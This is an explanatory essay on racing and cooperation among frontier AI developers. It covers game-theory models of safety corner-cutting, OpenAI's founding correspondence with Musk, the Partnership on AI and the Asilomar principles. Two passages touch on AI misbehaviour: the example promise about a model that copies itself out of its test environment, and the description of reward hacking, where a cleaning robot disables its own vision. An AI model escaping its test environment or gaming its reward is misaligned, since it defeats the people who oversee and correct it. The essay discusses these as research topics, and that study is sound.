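# Cooperation and racing among AI developers: what was promised and forecast, and what they did

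## Kinds of cooperation, and how to check a promise against conduct

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time, and there have never been many. Since the mid-2010s, the people who run these companies and the researchers who watch them have worried about a race: competition in which each developer moves faster, or tests less, than it would if its rivals were not close. They usually fear corner-cutting, in which a company skips, shortens or weakens safety work to release or advance sooner. Over the same years, many of them also promised, proposed or predicted cooperation: rivals would share what they learned about safety, slow down together, or even stop competing with whoever was ahead. Much of this discussion was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable intellectual work.

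### The companies

Google DeepMind is the oldest of the main developers. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 as DeepMind, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a nonprofit in San Francisco, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Musk left in 2018, and a year later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

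Former colleagues at OpenAI founded several of the American AI developers that now compete with it. A group of employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left over disagreements about AI safety and founded Anthropic in January 2021. Three other former OpenAI leaders also started companies, Musk with xAI in 2023, Ilya Sutskever with Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati with Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Meta competes with all of these companies, as do the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

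### Four kinds of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers acts of very different weight, and the useful way to sort them is by what the company gives up.

A company gives up little by sharing safety findings, for example by publishing a testing method or warning rivals about a flaw that their models probably have too. It spends some staff time, may embarrass itself, and occasionally gives away a technique that also makes models more capable.

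In a joint evaluation, developers run safety tests on each other's models and report the results. This is a more demanding form of cooperation because each developer lets a competitor's staff look for faults in its product.

Companies that slow down together lose revenue and competitive position for as long as the slowdown lasts. A company loses the most if it slows down and the others do not.

A developer yields to a rival when it stops competing with it. OpenAI promised in 2018 to do this if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first (the stop-and-assist clause).

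Researchers often use "cooperation" more narrowly. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) count a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and as defecting if it does not. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete as hard as they like on research. Cooperation between rivals is also not always good for others. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from fixing prices.

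### Why two careful developers may still cut corners

The table shows the payoffs for two hypothetical developers, A and B, with A's listed first. Both would rather that everyone tested carefully, but each must decide how much to test without controlling what the other does. The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them for rival states. Only their ranking matters.

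| | B tests carefully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A tests carefully | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B tests carefully, A gets 3 for testing carefully too and 4 for cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 for testing carefully and 2 for cutting corners. So A does better by cutting corners whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut corners and get 2, when they could have had 3 by testing carefully. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor questions two robbers separately. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

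Trust does not help here, because A gains by cutting corners even if it is certain that B will be careful. A promise to be careful changes nothing unless the developer who made it would lose something by breaking it.

Now suppose that each developer would hold back provided the other did:

| | B tests carefully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A tests carefully | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

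Each side now does best to take care if the other does, but still does best to cut corners if the other cuts them. Game theorists call this an assurance game (also a stag hunt or trust dilemma). It has two equilibria, outcomes from which neither side gains by changing course alone. Both sides are better off when both take care, and the obstacle to reaching that outcome is their doubt about each other.

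Askell and colleagues give the general rule that a company should cooperate if its expected payoff from cooperating, given the probability p that the other side cooperates, is higher than its expected payoff from defecting. In the second table, A's expected payoff is 5p from taking care and 3p + (1 − p) from cutting corners, so care is better once p is above one third. In the first table, p would have to be above 2, which is impossible for a probability. The one-third figure means little in itself because it depends on the invented payoffs; with the hunting payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the threshold is three quarters. But in an assurance game p can exceed the threshold, so evidence about a rival's conduct can raise a company's estimate of p enough to make cooperation the better choice.

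The dispute over which game real developers are in is mostly about the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from the first table to the second in three steps. They lower the payoff for mutual racing because racing raises the risk of catastrophe, then lower the payoff for racing alone because a lead may not bring dominance, then raise the payoff for mutual restraint because cooperation reduces the risks further. The first two steps leave racing alone and mutual restraint tied at 3, and the two authors conclude that racing is no longer dominant. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because racing still does at least as well as restraint whatever the other side does, so a cautious player would still race. The game changes only at the last step, which rests on a judgment about how much cooperation can reduce the risks.

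The size of the danger matters just as much. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a single round gives each player 2 points if both develop unsafely and 1 point if both play safe. A single round poses no dilemma, because both players prefer to rush, but the risk builds up over a whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety therefore gives the higher expected score once the risk of disaster over the race passes about 13 percent. A developer that puts this risk at 5 percent would expect to do better if both rush, while one that puts it at 30 percent would expect to do better if both play safe, even if their public statements about safety are identical.

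In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result for two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses its speed of development from moment to moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, and pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up) is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can be an equilibrium.

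Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also reward restraint and punish the lack of it. Askell and colleagues note that this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt. They caution that this may not hold if AI progress becomes very rapid, which is now a live question, because the contest may then look more like a single round and the prospect of later rewards would lose its force.

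### Norms, commitments, proposals and forecasts

If doubt about the other side is the obstacle to cooperation, a conditional commitment can help. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about states, describes one player credibly binding itself to cooperate if the other does, which is enough to bring the other in. Making the commitment credible is hard, and the paper classes a public statement as a relatively weak way to do it, since a player that goes back on its statement loses some credibility and perhaps little else.

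It therefore matters what kind of statement a company or researcher has made. A norm is a view of how developers in general ought to behave, such as the 2017 Asilomar principle that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards. That principle names no company and sets no penalty. A binding commitment places an obligation on a named party, which faces a penalty if it fails to meet it. The penalty can be damages in court, though for AI companies it has more often been a loss of reputation. A proposal is a plan that someone hopes others will adopt, such as the windfall clause, a contract by which an AI company would give away a rising share of extremely large profits. A company that has not signed up to a proposal cannot break it. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and the forecaster's only obligation is to be right.

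Commitments also differ in the kind of cost they impose. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed AI promises as costly signals, meaning statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. A public pledge to test models ties the company's hands. Money spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost. Continuing verification is paid for over time, while research into more interpretable models is paid for up front, but the company may earn the money back. The pledge is the easiest of these to make and to reword later.

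### Turning a sentence into a test

Suppose a company called Halden publishes a promise to "work with its peers so that competition never comes at the expense of safety." It is hard to think of conduct that would clearly contradict this. Halden could send two people to a workshop each year, halve its testing time, and still claim it had kept its promise.

A checkable version of the promise would be: "If any test shows that an unreleased Halden model can copy itself out of its test environment, Halden will send the finding to the other signatories within 30 days, and will not release the model until it has fixed the fault." This version specifies a party (Halden), an action (send the finding, hold the release), a deadline (30 days) and a trigger (the test result that brings the promise into force). Halden would break the promise if it released the model before fixing the fault or failed to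 send the finding within 30 days.

Few real promises come in this form, so whoever checks them has to make them more precise afterward, which can make the check unfair. The checker should add no requirements beyond those in the original wording, and should settle on the test before looking up what the company did.

With the test fixed, there are five possible verdicts:

- Kept: the trigger arrived and the company did what it had promised, in time. Halden's model escapes in a test, the other signatories have the finding by day 20, and the release waits for the fix.
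- Broken: the trigger arrived and the company did something else, or nothing.
- Withdrawn: the company took the promise back before the trigger arrived, whether by announcement or by quietly editing a web page. If Halden deletes the sentence the week after the escape and then releases the model, the verdict is broken.
- Never triggered: the promise stands, and its condition has not come about.
- Too vague to judge: two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether the company did what it said. Halden's original sentence belongs here.

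A forecast is "kept" if it came true and "broken" if it failed. For a promise, "broken" describes the developer's conduct, not its motive. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may defect without meaning to because it fails to foresee the consequences of spending little on safety.

A vague agreement does harm well before anyone judges whether it was kept. There may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, which leaves rivals with nothing definite to respond to. This is a problem in an assurance game, because a company's willingness to hold back depends on what it can see the others doing.

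### Cheap promises and hidden conduct

A kept promise can be poor evidence of cooperation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this point about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, using a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

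States tend to sign treaties they can comply with, so Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation", the distance between what it requires and what states would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side can threaten two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, and even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

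The same reasoning applies to the four kinds of cooperation. A company that publishes safety research may be doing so because it helps with hiring, and a company that delays a model may simply not have finished it. We can't infer much from either act about whether the company would give up a lead. We would need to compare what the company did with what it would have done anyway, which nobody observes. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at signing, or the trend before it, as a crude substitute. For an AI developer, that might be how long it tested its previous model.

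The opposite error is to miss cooperation that took place out of public view. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made in 2023, using only behaviour the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, but it was 17 percent on the promise to secure model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy, and 11 companies got zero on that promise. A zero there might mean bad security, or decent security that the company never described in public. Private warnings between laboratories are even harder to count, because they may leave no public trace until someone mentions them in an interview or a court filing.

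Firms can also hide that they are racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing was harder to sustain when firms could keep new capabilities internal for a while before deployment, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival could respond. A company that has released nothing for six months may be holding back or training its next model.

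## 2013–2016: A model of an AI race, and the founding of OpenAI

In October 2013, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of how much safety rival teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. In most versions of the model, adding a team makes a disaster more likely, and so does hostility between teams. DeepMind was then three years old. Two years later, a group of people who were afraid of what it might do founded a competitor, OpenAI.

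### How the model works

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI. Capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

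After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's success. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

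The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 5, that point rarely changes who wins. If µ is close to 0, the team that takes the most risk wins, and in equilibrium the teams take almost no precautions.

### Two teams

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

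Both teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to that team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε, so its expected loss is ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(2e). If that figure is above 1, both teams choose full safety.

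With µ and enmity (e) both at 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. The teams also do worse at enmity 1, where each can expect a payoff of 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it could expect if both were fully safe, according to the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later extension of the model.

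### Why information can raise the danger

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams take more risks. A weak team can win only if its rival is even weaker, so it gives up little by cutting safety, and stronger teams then have to cut safety too to stay ahead. With two teams, a team with capability c chooses safety level s = c/(1 + e) in equilibrium, where e is enmity, as long as that value is below 1. When µ and enmity are both 1, the strongest possible team takes half the possible precautions and the weakest takes none.

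If everyone knows everyone's capability, the more capable team always wins, but it has to keep its safety low enough that the other team has no reason to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level s. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth roughly s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, where e is the enmity between the teams. These are equal at s = Δ/e, so the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and it has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

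The paper's formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They call this an information hazard, a case in which people would be better off not knowing. When enmity and µ are both low, teams that already know their own strength can be safer if they also know their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know in those conditions and to keep it private otherwise, though they admit that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

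In the model, adding teams raises the danger when capabilities are either unknown to everyone or public. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the danger. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because the winner among five is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended encouraging groups to merge. A more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also counts against having many competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) says that in this model, splitting up an industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

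The information result has held up less well. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) describes two opposing effects of learning a rival's capability: states may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety to win. In that model, public information is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. The 2013 race is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins, so it is a poor guide to a market in which the second-best AI company also profits.

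### What the model leaves out

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once. It cannot watch what a rival does and respond, or sign a contract. Armstrong and colleagues mention that friendlier teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium, but they don't model such an agreement. Disasters are all or nothing, so there are no smaller accidents that might frighten the teams into being more careful.

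Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, added repeated rounds. Developers race in pairs over many rounds and choose in each one whether to follow safety procedures. Safe development costs more. Unsafe development is v times as fast, but carries a risk p of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers earn some income in every round, and there is a large prize at the end. Some developers are always safe, some never are, and others start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Over time, developers imitate the strategies that earn the most.

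In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers share it after the full number of rounds, while two unsafe ones share it v times sooner, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Two developers therefore do better if both are safe when v(1 − p) is below 1, meaning p is above 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe development prevails only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, unsafe development prevails even though everyone would do better if everyone were safe.

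Developers who copy their rivals do not change this result. They do better in long races, where the income from each round matters more than a distant prize. With a prize of 10,000 and an income of 4 per round, the prize far outweighs the total income in a race of 100 rounds but hardly matters in a race of a million. So reciprocity, the usual hope for cooperation between rivals, may fail if developers believe the finish is near.

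Han and colleagues find that below 33 percent, unsafe development is also better for the group, which consists only of the developers, and they warn that regulation in that range could do harm. Even in the version where a setback spreads, it affects only others in the race, so the result gives no reason to let AI companies take risks with everyone else.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a version of this race with 338 participants, who played in pairs with a maximum setback risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants did respond to their opponents, whose unsafe moves nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker, since being behind significantly predicted unsafe choices in only one of the two fullest statistical models. Both findings come from exploratory analysis. The data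 supported neither of two hypotheses registered in advance, that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Unsafe choices were about as common at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent.

Information also has different effects once rivals can react. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) suppose that either of two firms can stop for good, and that its rival finds out only after a delay. If the delay is too long, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, those equilibria disappear. This result concerns information about conduct, while the 2013 result concerns information about capability, so one can consistently want rivals to know whether a laboratory has paused but not how far ahead it is. However, when firms have only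 moderate trust in each other's rationality, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

### The founding of OpenAI

In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that hoped to put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interest. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, would share any patents with the world, and would "freely collaborate" with other institutions. Musk publicly justified spreading the technology by arguing that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest (quoted in The Kurzweil Library, *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*).

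Most of this is too vague to judge as a promise. OpenAI could strongly encourage publication, for example, and still publish very little. Sharing patents is a definite action, but the announcement set no terms for it. The most precise figure was the $1 billion that the funders had "committed", but the announcement gave no date for it. OpenAI (2024) said that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others did not give.

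That exchange is one of many that became public around Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails. Because they come from the two sides of a court case and some passages are still blacked out, they can show that a founder held a view but not how often anyone argued against it.

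OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, which owned DeepMind, from the beginning. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange as a court document. A month later, Altman proposed a lab that would build the first general AI, make safety a central requirement and use the technology to empower individuals. In November, Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity, rather than any one company, winning.

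OpenAI was competing for staff before it opened. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer, and suggested raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. According to Brockman, OpenAI gave the founding team $100,000 more the next day and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. In February 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", a view that corresponds to enmity close to 1 in the 2013 model.

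Musk also thought DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. In the same email, which OpenAI (2024) published on its site that December, he wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to win, but it makes a race worse if everyone cuts safety when a rival seems close.

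### A check on Google, or one more racer

Within weeks, the founders heard an objection to their plan to open-source AI. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk that doing so would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk, and linked to a blog post by the writer Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the post for the others as arguing that openness would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI.

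Sutskever conceded much of this. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly the medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". This exchange took place three weeks after the public announcement, which had mentioned no such limit. But the founders did not treat the limit as a secret. In March, Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

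A less open OpenAI would still have been another competitor. The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues can be used to work out whether a new team should enter a race, though they don't consider that question themselves. Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to compete with a lone developer, with µ = 1 and each knowing only its own capability. Without a competitor, the lone developer takes full precautions and succeeds, which the newcomer values at 1 minus its enmity. If the newcomer joins, the chance that the race ends safely is 44 percent when both have enmity 0.5, and 33 percent when both have enmity 1. Anyone who doesn't care which team wins is therefore worse off in both cases if the newcomer joins. At enmity 0.5, the newcomer itself gets 0.5 by staying out and 0.33 by joining. At enmity 1, it gets 0 by staying out and 0.17 by joining. The newcomer does better by joining once enmity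 is above about 0.77.

The founders' answer to this, though they did not put it in these terms, was that a safe AI in the hands of one company could itself be a catastrophe. In the 2013 model, that outcome counts as a success. In September 2017, when Musk was negotiating for control of a planned for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, and so objected to a structure that would give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quotes this passage. Two other replies to the calculation are that Google was not alone in 2015, since Facebook was also spending heavily, and that a company with no rivals might still be careless.

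But to act as a counterweight to Google, OpenAI had to be about as strong as Google, which made it hard to avoid racing. By July 2017 Sutskever was telling Musk that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member then advising Musk, pointed out that a laboratory too poor to compete might make things worse by publishing, because Google could copy its advances at once. Brockman also distrusted the Partnership on AI, an industry body for cooperation, which he described as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

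Musk now accepts part of the objection. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he said that the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow. His statement is weak evidence that they did, since he runs a competitor to both companies and Google might have moved just as fast without them.

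The founders saw the danger at the time. In the same January 2018 exchange, Brockman wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

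## 2016–2018: Shared research, the Partnership on AI and the Asilomar principle

While OpenAI's founders were writing to each other about the danger of a DeepMind victory, safety researchers at the two laboratories were starting to work together. Neither sold AI models to the public yet, so they had few customers to lose to each other.

### Two papers across company lines

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) proposed five research problems about accidents, meaning harm caused by an AI system's poor design. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, a Google laboratory separate from DeepMind. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They thought talk of superintelligent machines often became needlessly speculative, and wanted problems that researchers could already run experiments on.

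Their main example is a robot that cleans offices. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking). It should handle a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but it can't ask a person about every object (scalable oversight). It should try out ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). What it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

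Other laboratories also worked on the listed problems. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of them into small test environments, and credits work that Amodei co-wrote for two of them. DeepMind tested two learning algorithms, which learned to maximise the reward they received but failed where it differed from what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm had a way to handle such a difference.

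By then Amodei and Christiano had moved to OpenAI. In June 2017 they published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) with Tom Brown, who listed no employer, and three DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. The group wanted to train AI on tasks for which nobody can write down a good reward. Reinforcement learning normally needs a formula that scores what the program does, and such a formula is hard to write for a task like scrambling an egg.

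Their method learns the score from a person's choices. The person watches two clips of the program's attempts, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the clips the person prefers. The program trains on those scores, and its new behaviour provides more clips to compare.

If the predictor gives the two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the modelled probability that the person prefers the first is

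e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73 percent. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the choices people made. To save people's time, Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors and asked about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking clips at random.

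With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary training on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed, and the program never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. People had to give feedback throughout training. When all the comparisons came at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept rallies going endlessly. A follow-up by researchers from the two companies, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added recordings of people doing the task.

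This was real cooperation, and the 2017 paper thanks both companies for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration", but neither had to slow down or give up a lead. The work also had commercial value that was hard to see at the time. Developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, so a joint safety project helped to create the products over which the companies now compete. The collaboration did not end the distrust between their leaders either. Sutskever and Brockman wrote their warning about an "AGI dictatorship" three months later.

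### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google (with DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced a nonprofit, the Partnership on AI. In their press release, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies said it would conduct research, recommend best practices and divide its board seats equally between companies and outsiders. They also said it did not intend to lobby governments. Its first co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) described it as breaking down barriers between AI teams at the leading companies.

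Suleyman and Horvitz told journalists on launch day that the Partnership on AI was not a regulator and would not impose sanctions on a company that violated its ethics, according to Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM, and Microsoft created a partnership to make AI*. Members "endeavor to uphold" the eight principles in the Partnership's *Tenets*. One is to strive for a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists, and another includes working to make AI robust and reliable. None of the eight covers how fast to develop AI, what tests to run before a release, or what to do when a rival is close.

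Apple joined the Partnership on AI as a founding member in January 2017, and Amodei took one of the independent board seats that month (TechNewsWorld, *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*). OpenAI became a partner that May, alongside civil-liberties groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (Xconomy, *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*, 2017).

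Some members left the Partnership. The Chinese search company Baidu joined in 2018 and left in 2020. Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) quotes the Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, as saying that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021. Money may have been the reason, since company partners make a yearly contribution. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* does not list Baidu, Human Rights Watch or the Electronic Frontier Foundation among its partners.

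The digital-rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in 2020 after about a year. It wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitude or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Lyons replied that the Partnership worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. Access Now cared most about human rights, especially facial recognition, so its experience is only indirect evidence about racing.

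Today the Partnership mostly writes guidance. In 2025 it published reports on AI agents, AI-generated media, the treatment of workers and government policy, and it added 13 partners. It lists OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as partners, but not Anthropic or xAI. Companies provide 53 percent of its revenue. In July 2026 the Partnership announced a public database of what organisations are doing about responsible AI and a yearly report on whether those efforts work. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the field has enough principles but lacks proof.

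The Partnership's own timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, records that in 2022 Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's advice on hiring people to prepare training data, and Meta cited its publication norms when releasing a language model. In 2023 the Partnership also issued guidance on deploying large models safely. But nothing in the timeline, the tenets or the governance rules shows that it ever obliged a member to run a safety test or hold back a model. *Transparency and Governance* states that no partner can dictate the Partnership's findings, but it gives the Partnership no comparable power over its partners. When several leading developers wanted an industry body for the safety of the most advanced models, they set up a new one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023.

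Most of the tenets are too vague to judge as promises. It is fair to criticize the Partnership for aiming low, but not for failing to enforce rules, because its founders never said it would.

### How the Asilomar principles came about

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the participants, who included DeepMind's three founders; Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Amodei from OpenAI; Yann LeCun from Facebook; and Andrew Ng from Baidu. Legg and Amodei sat on the same panel about technical safety research, five months before their joint paper.

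The organisers had condensed views from existing reports on AI into a list of draft principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers then surveyed attendees before the meeting and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts, proposed new principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers asked all attendees how much they supported each version. At least 90 percent of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

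A 90 percent threshold shows broad agreement, but it also favours wording that hardly anyone could object to. For example, a draft that required companies to delay a release would have failed if more than a tenth of participants had opposed it. As in the orchestra example from Downs and colleagues, people find it easy to agree on something undemanding.

The vote also included only people at the conference. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had attended the institute's previous conference but not this one, refused to sign. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the principles were often ambiguous and that the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret them reasonably. He wanted developers to disclose what their advanced systems were for and how they worked, and cited Volkswagen, which had used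 secret software to cheat on emissions tests.

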